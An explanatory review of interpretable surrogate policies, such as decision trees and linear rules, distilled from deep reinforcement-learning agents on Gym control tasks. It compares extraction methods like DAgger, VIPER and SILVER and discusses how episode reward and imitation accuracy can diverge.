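# Interpretability and performance trade-offs in surrogate policies for deep reinforcement-learning agents on OpenAI Gym control tasks

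## Which agents, tasks and surrogates are compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Such agents can balance poles, land simulated spacecraft and play video games, but nobody can work out an agent's strategy by reading the network's numbers, of which there are often thousands. One way to explain such an agent is to train a much simpler policy, such as a small decision tree or a linear rule, to imitate it. The trained network is the teacher (many papers write "oracle" or "expert"), and the simple policy is its surrogate. Researchers have tested many surrogates on a small group of control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a software library that OpenAI released in 2016 and that now continues as Gymnasium.

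### Reinforcement learning on CartPole

The best-known of these tasks is CartPole. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. At every time step the agent receives the state as four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force. The simulator computes the next state and gives a reward of +1. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, in the Gymnasium documentation, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out. The episode reward, or return, is the sum of the rewards, so on CartPole it equals the number of steps the episode lasted.

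Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes such a problem as a Markov decision process ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, R gives the reward for an action in a state, and p gives the probability of each next state. A policy π assigns an action to every state, π(s) = a, or a probability to every action, π(a|s). Two functions measure how good a policy is:

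- The value function V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π.
- The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows π after that.

A critical state is one in which a wrong action loses much of the future reward. For example, if the pole leans 10 degrees to the right and is still falling, pushing the cart right moves it back under the pole and may save the episode, while pushing it left ends the episode almost at once. The Q-values of the two actions therefore differ greatly. When the pole is upright and at rest, the agent can correct either push on the next step, so the Q-values are nearly equal.

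The teachers differ in which of these functions they learn. Deep Q-Network (DQN) trains a network to approximate the Q-function. It builds on Q-learning, which corrects its estimate after every step from s to s′ with reward r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, the learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a policy network directly and estimates V alongside it. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt and colleagues, 2023) uses teachers trained with PPO, DQN and a third algorithm, TD3, because no single one solved all its tasks. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning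 by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses ready-made PPO and DQN agents from a public collection for the simpler tasks. The choice of algorithm limits how a surrogate can learn from its teacher, since VIPER, a variant of the imitation method DAgger, needs Q-values and a PPO agent does not compute them.

Even on CartPole, the agent's network is hard to follow. *Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees for Reinforcement Learning (And How to Train Them)* (Silva, 2020) shows a very small one, with four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. To work out a single action by hand, a reader has to multiply the four state variables by each hidden unit's weights, add up the results for each unit, then do the same for the two outputs and compare them, which takes 24 multiplications. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common default, has 4,610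 weights and biases on this task. Each hidden unit also mixes position, velocity and angle, and the non-linear steps between layers make the effect of one variable depend on the others, so a reader can't look at a single weight to find, for example, the tilt at which the agent pushes right.

### The tasks

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the library as the updated and maintained version of Gym. Version 1.3.0 was released in April 2026 (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*). Earlier papers refer to Gym and later ones mostly to Gymnasium, but the control tasks differ only in version number. CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum form the classic control group, which Towers and colleagues recommend for quick and simple evaluations.

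In MountainCar, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, each step changes the velocity by 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position), where the action is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right). Gravity can therefore outweigh the engine, and the car has to rock back and forth to gather speed. In the continuous version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent chooses any force between −1 and 1 and loses reward for using it, so an agent that has never found the flag has a reason to stand still. This makes the task harder for a teacher, which has to find the flag by exploring, than for a surrogate, which can copy the solution.

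Acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed point. The agent applies torque at the joint between the links to swing the free end above a given height (Farama Foundation, *Acrobot*). In Pendulum, the agent has to swing a single link upright and hold it there. The penalty grows with the angle θ from upright, the angular velocity ω and the torque u (Farama Foundation, *Pendulum*).

LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad, belongs to a different group, named after the Box2D physics engine, which simulates collisions and contact forces that the classic control tasks leave out. Papers on surrogates often still group it with the classic control tasks, as Kohler and colleagues do. The table gives its current specification from the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*. The Gymnasium pages give no threshold for either MountainCar task, so those two values come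 from OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a Gym wiki page where users recorded their scores.

| Task and version | State variables | Actions | Reward | Step limit | Solved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v1 | 4: cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | 2 discrete pushes | +1 per step | 500 (v0: 200) | 475 (v0: 195) |
| MountainCar-v0 | 2: position, velocity | 3 discrete | −1 per step | 200 | −110 |
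| MountainCarContinuous-v0 | 2: position, velocity | 1 continuous force | −0.1 × force² per step, +100 at the flag | 999 | 90 |
| Acrobot-v1 | 6: sine and cosine of two joint angles, two angular velocities | 3 discrete torques | −1 per step, 0 on reaching the height | 500 | −100 |
| Pendulum-v1 | 3: sine and cosine of the angle, angular velocity | 1 continuous torque | −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²) per step | 200 | none |
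| LunarLander-v3 | 8: two coordinates, two velocities, angle, angular velocity, two leg contacts | 4 discrete engine commands (or 2 continuous) | more for being close to the pad, slow and level; +10 per leg on the ground; small fuel costs; last step +100 for coming to rest, −100 for crashing or leaving the view | 1,000 | 200 |

The thresholds for calling a task "solved" are less authoritative than the word suggests. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman et al., 2016) proposed them for measuring how fast an algorithm learns, by counting the episodes it needs to exceed a given average. Each task's threshold was chosen "in an ad-hoc way", for example at 90% of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. Later authors used the same thresholds to judge whether surrogates succeed, usually by their average over 100 episodes.

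They do not always use the same thresholds, either. For CartPole-v1 the current threshold is 475, but an earlier edition of *Cart Pole* gave 500, the highest return possible, and Kohler and colleagues use 490. A surrogate that averages 480 passes only the 475 threshold. Kohler and colleagues also list 90 for the discrete MountainCar and −110 for the continuous one, but these two values are almost certainly swapped. Every step of the discrete task subtracts a point, so no policy can reach 90, and the continuous task subtracts at most 0.1 × 999 = 99.9 points in total, so every policy would pass −110. Pendulum has no official threshold, and Kohler and colleagues set one at −400. For tasks without a predefined threshold, Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of episodes and chose a level that matched a quick and stable swing-up.

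Version numbers matter for a similar reason, since by convention the maintainers raise the number whenever a change alters how a task behaves. A CartPole policy that lets the cart drift slowly and leaves the track at step 300 earns a perfect 200 on v0 but a failing 300 on v1. Acrobot-v0 included the two joint angles directly in the state, while v1 gives the sine and cosine of each. A tree that tests one variable at a time can check whether an angle is above 1 radian in a single node on v0, but may need to test both the sine and the cosine on v1. LunarLander-v3 fixed a fault that made the simulation non-deterministic, so results on v2, the version in many older papers, are not strictly comparable with those on v3.

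### The surrogate families

Most surrogates in this literature are decision trees. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists 17 works that imitate an agent with a decision tree, nine that use graphs and five that use programs. A decision tree applies a series of tests, starting at its root, and each result determines which branch to follow until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path, so a tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight leaves.

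An axis-parallel tree tests one state variable at each node, for example whether the pole angle exceeds 0.02 radians. The usual algorithm for growing one is CART (Classification and Regression Trees). Each test is easy to read, but the tree needs many small splits, arranged like a staircase, to approximate a boundary that runs diagonally through the state space. CartPole has such a boundary because the direction to push depends on both the pole's angle and its angular velocity.

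An oblique tree handles this case with fewer nodes. As Engelhardt and colleagues define it, each node compares a weighted sum of the state variables o₁ to oₙ with a threshold τ:

w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₙoₙ ≤ τ

Oblique splits make the tree shallower but each node harder to read. An oblique node holds five numbers on CartPole (four weights and the threshold) and nine on LunarLander.

Soft trees, also called differentiable trees, replace the yes-or-no answer at each node with a number between 0 and 1 and blend the leaves in proportion. This lets the designer train the whole tree by gradient descent, like a neural network. A soft tree is not very readable, since every leaf contributes to every action. After training, Silva therefore keeps only the variable with the largest weight at each node and replaces the smooth test with a hard one. The result is an ordinary axis-parallel tree, but not exactly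 the policy that earned the reward during training.

Linear policies have no branches. With a continuous action, the weighted sum of the state variables is the action. With discrete actions, the policy computes one weighted sum per action and takes the highest, and logistic regression is the standard way to fit the weights. Kohler and colleagues print such a policy for MountainCar, with x for position and v for velocity:

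- accelerate left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- accelerate right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 with the car rolling left at v = −0.02, the three scores are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the car accelerates left. If it rolls right at the same speed, they are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and it accelerates right. So near the valley floor, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds momentum. A reader can work this out by calculating the scores, but would struggle to see it from the nine coefficients alone.

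Short programs are the most loosely defined family. Verma and colleagues, whose work Engelhardt and colleagues discuss, used a neural agent to guide a search for programs that resemble PID controllers. These are the standard feedback rules in engineering, and they respond to an error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The families also overlap. On a task with two actions, an oblique tree of depth 1 is the same as a linear policy, and Kohler and colleagues rewrite trees, linear policies and small networks as plain Python code to compare them.

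### Explaining an agent and replacing it

A surrogate can either explain an agent or replace it. When it explains the agent, the network continues to act, and people consult the tree to understand what the network does. Engelhardt and colleagues favour replacement, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for building models that are interpretable from the start rather than explaining opaque ones. They need the network to construct their tree, but the finished tree can run without it. Saulières separates both uses from policies that are "inherently understandable", where the designer trains a single readable policy without an opaque teacher.

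The same tree can be used to explain the teacher or to replace it, but the two uses have different standards. A tree used as an explanation should agree with the teacher even where the teacher errs, because a tree that corrects a mistake misrepresents the agent in use. A replacement only has to act well, so departures from the teacher that raise the return are welcome. A high return is therefore good evidence that a tree can replace the teacher, but much weaker evidence that it explains the teacher accurately.

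For both purposes, a surrogate is useful only if it is simple enough to read, but simplifying it may reduce its reward. Silva expected in 2020 that it generally would, and advised anyone who wanted only performance to use a neural network. Engelhardt and colleagues reported in 2023 that small trees often earned more reward than the networks they had learned from. Kohler and colleagues found in 2025 that the effect of simplicity varies by task, and that no family of policies gives the best balance on every task. For a given task version, set of state features and teacher, the question is how much return a policy loses as it becomes simpler, and whether that happens because simple policies cannot do the task or because the training method failed to find one that can.

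## How is a simple surrogate extracted from a trained agent?

Nearly all extraction methods label a set of states with the actions the teacher takes in them, then fit the surrogate to these examples using an ordinary supervised learner, such as CART for trees or logistic regression for linear policies. The methods differ mainly in which states they include and how much weight they give each one.

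### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. The trained agent, called the teacher, plays some episodes while a program logs every state and action, and a learning algorithm then fits a surrogate to the log. Kohler and colleagues trace the idea to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work on ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle. Cloning needs only the teacher's actions, so it works whether the teacher was trained with DQN, PPO or any other algorithm.

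The log contains only states the teacher visited. This is a weakness because the surrogate is simpler than the teacher and will sometimes act differently. On CartPole, one wrong push may leave the pole leaning further than it ever did under the teacher. The log has no examples of such a lean, so the surrogate's next push is little better than a guess, and a second wrong push tilts the pole even further.

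These errors reduce reward more in longer episodes. Suppose a surrogate departs from the teacher in one state out of 1,000 and, in the worst case, every departure ends the episode. With a limit of 200 steps, the surrogate loses about 19 steps on average, and with a limit of 500, it loses about 107. The loss is more than five times as large for a limit 2.5 times as long, because a longer episode has more chances for a first error and more reward left to lose after it. For small error rates, the loss grows roughly with the square of the episode length.

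Many tasks tolerate small errors. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) found that cloning was enough to extract a good linear policy from a DQN teacher on MountainCarContinuous, with the force divided into 50 discrete actions. They attribute this to the limited impact of small errors in that task. A car that pushes the wrong way for one step loses a little speed and can swing again, whereas in a balancing task small errors quickly compound.

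Engelhardt and colleagues, in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, examined why cloned trees failed on Pendulum and found two problems with the data. The first is oversampling near the equilibrium. A good teacher swings the pendulum up quickly and holds it there for the rest of the episode, so most of the logged states are upright and nearly identical, and a small tree that fits the log well may still be unable to swing the pendulum up. The second is that some states are missing. A successful teacher avoids unfavourable regions, so the log has no examples of what it would do there.

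One remedy is to disturb the teacher while it runs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a technique for tree surrogates of a TD3 teacher called "Noisy Oracle Rollouts". It adds Gaussian noise to the teacher's actions, which forces the system into near-failure states, and puts extra emphasis on data from the start of each episode. The log then includes recoveries, but random noise determines which near-failures it contains, and the surrogate's own mistakes may lead to different states.

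### DAgger

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2010, collects the missing states by letting the surrogate act. In the version that Kohler and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits, with its actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the data.
3. Run the surrogate and record the states it visits.
4. Query the teacher for its action in each of these states, and add the new pairs to the data.
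5. Fit a new surrogate to all the data collected so far, and repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

From the second round of DAgger on, the surrogate's actions determine which states the episode visits, and the teacher only supplies the labels. If the first CartPole tree lets the cart drift towards the right-hand edge, the next training set contains many states near that edge, each labelled with the push the teacher would make. DAgger is the same as behaviour cloning if it stops after the first fit.

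DAgger requires a teacher that can label new states throughout training. Dispoto and colleagues consider this the main drawback of the approach, because it rules out learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The labels may also be poor in states the teacher rarely visited during its own training.

DAgger also normally counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, which hurts small surrogates most. A tree with only a few leaves can't match the teacher's action in every state. It may use its few splits on states where either action would do and choose the wrong action in a critical state.

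### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with VIPER, short for Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction. They wanted trees small enough for software to prove safety properties about them. VIPER gives each state a weight based on the teacher's value function and Q-function:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The minimum runs over all actions a, so the weight is the reward at stake if the surrogate takes the worst action in s and the teacher acts from then on. Suppose that in a CartPole state with a falling pole, the right push has a Q-value of 90 and the wrong one 10, while in a state with an upright pole the values are 100 and 98. The weights are 80 and 2, so the first state counts 40 times as much. The algorithm has five steps:

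1. Start with an empty dataset D and use the teacher as the first policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes, label every visited state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to D.
3. Draw a new dataset D′ from D, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a decision tree to D′ with CART. This tree becomes the current policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N trees, and return the one that does best in cross-validation.

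Step 3 lets VIPER use CART unchanged, since drawing a state 40 times as often has, on average, the same effect as multiplying its error by 40. It also reduces the oversampling of states near the equilibrium, which Engelhardt and colleagues later described, because those states usually have low weights.

With two actions, the weight equals the value lost by taking the wrong one, provided the teacher picks the better one. With more actions, the weight can overstate this loss. In a LunarLander state where one action would be disastrous and the other three are about equally good, the weight is high even if the tree only confuses two of the good actions.

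For PPO agents and other teachers without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-values with the log-probability the teacher assigns to each action. This measures how much more likely the teacher is to choose one action than another, which may not match how much the choice affects reward. Kohler and colleagues did not use this substitute and applied the weighting only to DQN teachers.

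#### The performance bound

The theory behind VIPER starts from the loss ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), where π is the surrogate. This is the expected reward lost when the surrogate chooses one action in s and the teacher takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues prove that over an episode of T steps,

teacher's return − surrogate's return = T × (average of ℓ over the states the surrogate visits)

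The proof adds up the losses of all steps. The value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the two returns. The identity supports both parts of the method because it averages over the surrogate's own states, which DAgger collects, and counts each error by its loss, which the weights approximate.

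From this they derive a bound for Q-DAgger, the general algorithm from which VIPER comes, and compare it with the earlier bound for DAgger. With high probability, at least one of the surrogates trained along the way satisfies:

- DAgger: loss of return ≤ u × T × ε + Õ(1)
- Q-DAgger: loss of return ≤ T × ε_w + Õ(1)

Here ε is the average training error of the best policy in the chosen family, ε_w is the same average with each error multiplied by the state's weight, and Õ(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor u is the most reward the agent can lose through a single wrong action. In a task with critical states, such as CartPole, u can be as large as the reward for the whole episode, so DAgger's bound grows with T² even if the surrogate handles those states well. Q-DAgger's bound grows only linearly with T as long as the surrogate is accurate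 in the critical states.

For example, suppose an episode has 200 steps, the error rate is 1%, and the worst error loses all 200 points. Leaving out the remainder, DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, which is more than the surrogate could lose. If the errors all fall in states with a weight of 2, Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.01 × 2 = 4 points. Both methods may still produce the same surrogate, so DAgger's looser bound does not show that it performs worse.

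The guarantee is also of limited use in practice. The number of rounds it requires grows with T² times the square of the largest weight. In this example, that product is more than a billion before constants, while Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds in their main experiment. More importantly, the theorem assumes a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees is not convex. The proof therefore covers Q-DAgger with suitable learners, and the tree version, VIPER, is a heuristic based on it.

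#### Tree sizes on Pong

The practical evidence comes from the Atari game Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins. Bastani and colleagues gave the tree seven input variables, including the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, instead of raw images. Their DQN teacher won every game 21–0. They trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16, once with VIPER and once with unweighted DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached a given score (points won minus points lost).

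| Score reached | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

DAgger needed a tree about ten times as large as VIPER's to get a perfect score, and about 27 times as large to score 20. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes critical states. They also construct a small task in which the policy that agrees with the teacher more often earns less reward.

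A tree with 769 nodes is far too large for a person to read, but it was small enough for the intended analysis. Computing how far a state can change before the tree's action changes took under 3 seconds per state for the perfect-scoring VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the perfect-scoring DAgger tree. Raising the score from 20 to 21 made the VIPER tree six times as large.

### EPS, BB and ITER

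Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the states, using about 30,000 samples for each. They tested each method on seven tasks, at tree depths from 1 to 10, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

The first scheme, Episode Samples (EPS), is behaviour cloning. It has both of the problems they found on Pendulum.

The second, Bounding Box (BB), ignores the path of the episode. It first runs the teacher to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable, L and U, and its interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the values. It then draws states uniformly from a box that extends in each dimension from

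L − 1.5 × IQR to U + 1.5 × IQR

and cuts the box off at the task's own limits. The teacher labels each state. This removes the oversampling and covers regions the teacher avoids, but some of the random states can't occur. On Pendulum, a cosine of 0.9 and a sine of 0.9 do not belong to any angle. Engelhardt and colleagues solved that case by drawing the angle and computing both values from it, but constraints in other tasks may be harder to spot. A random LunarLander state, for instance, could have both legs on the ground while the craft is high above the pad. A teacher's action in such a state means little, and the tree may waste splits on it.

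Uniform sampling also covers the state space more sparsely as the number of variables grows. In MountainCar, which has two variables, 30,000 points are as dense as a grid with 173 values per variable. In LunarLander, which has eight, they are as dense as a grid with fewer than four.

The third scheme, Iterative Training of Explainable RL Models (ITER), starts with 20,000 samples from the teacher's episodes. In each round it does the following:

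1. Fit ten trees of the chosen depth to the current data.
2. Run each tree for several episodes and measure its return.
3. Take the tree with the highest return in any round so far, and pick 1,000 random states from those it visited.
4. Label these states with the teacher's actions and add them to the data.

The extraction procedure returns the best tree after ten rounds. More rounds brought no significant improvement because by then the tree mostly visited states that already had labels. Adding only the states where the tree and teacher disagreed made no noticeable difference either.

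Engelhardt and colleagues note that ITER is very similar to DAgger. Both collect states from an imperfect surrogate and label them with the teacher's actions, so ITER avoids BB's impossible states. ITER does less to reduce oversampling, because two thirds of its data still come from the teacher's own episodes. ITER was the only one of the three schemes to solve all seven tasks within a depth of 10.

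Engelhardt and colleagues grew oblique trees with an algorithm that starts from random splits. Its results varied so much that, whichever sampling scheme they used, they always grew ten trees and kept the one with the highest return. Unlike pure imitation, this selection favours trees that perform well over trees that agree with the teacher, so it is better suited to replacing the agent than to explaining it.

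### A comparison on 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these methods, distilling about 40,000 surrogates from ready-made teachers. They used 15 policy classes: linear policies, axis-parallel and oblique trees (each in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes), and small neural networks in four sizes, the smallest with two hidden layers of two units. They varied the imitation method (behaviour cloning, DAgger or Q-DAgger) and the total number of samples (50,000 or 100,000).

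About 35,000 of the surrogates are for what Kohler and colleagues call classic control, a group that also includes LunarLander and the two-legged robot BipedalWalker. Another 5,000 control simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and 400 play Atari games using lists of objects instead of images. The teachers were PPO and DQN agents for classic control, SAC agents for MuJoCo and DQN agents for Atari. Kohler and colleagues did not run Q-DAgger on MuJoCo because SAC is an algorithm for continuous actions, and the minimum in VIPER's weight would run over infinitely many of them.

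They measured each surrogate's return over 100 episodes and rescaled it so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. They then averaged the middle half of each method's scores (the interquartile mean) over all tasks and policy classes in a group. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both classic control and MuJoCo. They did not run behaviour cloning on Atari, so the two methods can't be compared there.

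The methods had the same sample budgets, so DAgger's advantage probably comes from where it collects its states, as Kohler and colleagues also suggest. The pooled averages do not show whether this advantage holds for every task or type of surrogate. A linear policy on MountainCar may gain nothing from DAgger, as Dispoto and colleagues' results on the continuous version suggest.

The value of VIPER's weighting is less clear from this study. Q-DAgger was the best method on Atari, but each task was repeated only five times. Kohler and colleagues used plain DAgger with 100,000 samples for their further analysis of classic control. The classic control comparison is uneven because the DAgger results include surrogates of PPO teachers and the Q-DAgger results do not. Weighting may matter more in games like Pong, where a tree can't match the teacher in every situation, than on tasks where even a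 small surrogate can fit the teacher well.

### Pruning a large tree

All the methods described so far fix the surrogate's size before training. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead fit a large tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, to state–action pairs from the teacher and then prune it. They run the tree and count how often each node is used. Their algorithm removes a batch of the least-used nodes and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately, until it has found the nodes whose removal lowers the return too much. It also merges neighbouring leaves with the same action.

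The repeated test is necessary because, as Ringer and Tokic note, some rarely used nodes are crucial for a high reward. A node that handles a falling pole may be used only once in an episode, yet prevent failure. VIPER finds such states through the teacher's Q-values, while pruning finds them by trial, which takes many more episodes but works with any teacher. On most of Ringer and Tokic's tasks, this procedure did better than limiting the tree's depth or removing splits that barely separated the actions. Like ITER, it selects the tree by its return, so the pruned tree can differ from the teacher wherever that doesn't reduce the reward.

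### EXPLAIN: distillation from recorded episodes

Sometimes the teacher is no longer available, or each query takes substantial resources. Dispoto and colleagues designed EXPLAIN (Explainable Policy distillation with Augmented Behavioral Cloning) to work from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each record contains the state, the teacher's action and the Q-values of all actions. The surrogate is a softmax regression, a linear policy that computes a weighted sum for each action and converts the sums into probabilities.

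EXPLAIN adds a second goal to behaviour cloning, based on the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the reward gained or lost by taking action a instead of following the teacher's policy. Training adjusts the weights to do two things at once:

- raise the probability of actions with a high advantage;
- keep the surrogate's probabilities close to the teacher's.

A factor η sets how strongly the second goal counts. EXPLAIN uses similar information to VIPER but in finer detail, because it accounts for how good each action is, while VIPER gives each state a single weight based on its worst action.

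The two goals come from a lower bound that Dispoto and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Pirotta and colleagues:

surrogate's return − teacher's return ≥ 𝔸 − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × D²

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and 𝔸 is the expected advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states the teacher visits, which is usually negative. The second term accounts for the surrogate drifting into states the teacher does not visit. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the discounted return is at most 100, so a difference of 0.015 in a single state makes the bound meaningless. The bound motivates the two goals but does not determine their balance, which Dispoto and colleagues set by hand, with η = 0.01 in their pendulum experiment.

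That experiment used Inverted Pendulum, a Gymnasium task similar to CartPole except that the agent chooses how hard to push the cart. The DQN teacher had 100 discrete actions, which a sine function mapped to forces, so several actions had the same effect. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, cloning alone produced a linear policy close to the teacher, and adding the advantage term raised the average return and reduced its variance over six seeds. However, this design favours the advantage term, because cloning penalises the surrogate for choosing a different action with an identical effect, even though both actions have the same advantage. The term was unnecessary on MountainCarContinuous, where Dispoto and colleagues found small errors less harmful.

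EXPLAIN does not solve the problem of missing states. The advantages indicate which errors in the states the teacher visited would substantially reduce return, but the data contain no information about other states.

### SILVER: states on the decision boundary

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) proposed fitting the surrogate only to states where the teacher switches from one action to another. Their method, later known as SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable Policy Via Explanation Regression), uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each player adds. SILVER uses them to divide credit for the teacher's action among the state variables.

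To calculate them, let v(C) be the teacher's average action over the states that share the current values of the variables in C. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in v when that variable joins the others, taken over all the orders in which they could join. For the velocity in MountainCar, which has only two variables, this gives

φ(velocity) = ½ [v(velocity) − v(none)] + ½ [v(position, velocity) − v(position)]

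Suppose a push to the left is coded as −1 and a push to the right as +1. The teacher pushes right in half of all states, in half of the states at the car's current position, and in every state at its current velocity. Then φ(velocity) = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1 and φ(position) = 0, so velocity accounts for the whole decision.

SILVER computes these values for every state in 100 episodes, which turns each state into a vector of Shapley values. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into as many groups as there are actions. The method then looks for boundary points, which are about equally far from the centres of two groups, finds the states they came from in a stored table, and fits a linear function to those states. For a DQN teacher on CartPole, with x and v for the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω for the pole's angle and angular velocity, the result was

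f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

The policy pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise, so it pushes right when the pole leans or falls to the right. Li and colleagues report that this rule reached the maximum return of 500, as did two similar rules, one from a PPO teacher and one from a teacher trained with A2C, a related algorithm.

The experiment tested each rule for only 10 episodes and did not compare it with a linear policy from ordinary behaviour cloning, so the results do not show whether the Shapley values helped. There is reason to doubt that they did. A state's Shapley values always add up to the teacher's action minus its average action. With two actions and a deterministic teacher, the clusters can at best recover which action the teacher took, and behaviour cloning already has that information.

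Li and colleagues report that their MountainCar rules from PPO and A2C did better than their teachers, but the rules as printed can't have produced the reported returns. They describe the task with two actions, left and right, although MountainCar-v0 has three. Their rule for PPO is f = 0.35x − v − 0.3, where a positive value means left. Gymnasium limits the position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the speed to 0.07, so f is negative in every possible state. The car would always accelerate right, which is not enough to climb out of the valley. The same is true of the rule for A2C. Perhaps the coefficients apply to rescaled variables.

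SILVER also depends on having only two actions. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, point out that with more actions, a state can lie close to several groups, so its position no longer determines which action it stands for. They kept the boundary points but queried the teacher for the action at each one. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, this produced 36 boundary states, one for each pair of the game's nine actions, which is very few for fitting a surrogate with 16 input variables.

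A year later, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary points. It trains the surrogate on every state that the teacher visits in 1,000 episodes, which is behaviour cloning, and uses the Shapley values only to describe which variables matter. On LunarLander, a linear regression that imitated a PPO teacher crashed the lander and ended with a return of −258% of the teacher's. Qian and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over the episode, a known weakness of behaviour cloning. But logistic regression kept 99% of the teacher's return on the same task, so cloning was not the only cause. Linear regression predicts the number of an action and rounds it, which treats LunarLander's four engine commands as points on a scale.

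## What do episode reward and surrogate accuracy measure, and when do they disagree?

Researchers judge surrogates mainly by episode reward, which measures how well a surrogate performs the task, and surrogate accuracy, which measures how often it chooses the same action as the teacher. A surrogate that matched the teacher in every state would earn the same reward. If the match is imperfect, a surrogate can fail the task even when it almost always agrees with the teacher, or succeed even when it usually disagrees.

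### Episode reward

To estimate the return of a policy π, researchers run it for n episodes, usually 100, and average the totals:

R(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ

Here rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of episode i. The average reflects only what the task rewards. CartPole, for example, gives one point per step whether the pole stands still or swings within the 12-degree limit. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree for CartPole that earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither the tree nor its teacher was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position.

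Equal returns can also hide different behaviour. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a tree of depth 7 and its TD3 teacher both kept the pole of InvertedPendulum-v4 up for the full 1,000 steps. The teacher adjusted its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between pushes in opposite directions, which would wear out a real motor. (The paper also gives the tree's swings as about 0.5 radians, which can't be right, since its episodes end at about 0.2.)

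#### Normalised return

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, because 100 points is a failure on CartPole and impossible on MountainCar. Kohler and colleagues therefore rescale them:

normalised return = (R(surrogate) − R(random)) / (R(teacher) − R(random))

Some papers instead report the surrogate's return as a percentage of the teacher's, which is misleading when returns are negative. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018), the DQN teacher averaged −126.43 on MountainCar and the best tree surrogate in the main comparison averaged −154.57. The tree did worse than the teacher, yet its return is 122% of the teacher's. A policy that never reaches the flag gets −200, or 158%. Normalising the returns with −200 as the random baseline ranks the policies correctly, with 0.62 for the tree and 0 for the policy that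 never reaches the flag.

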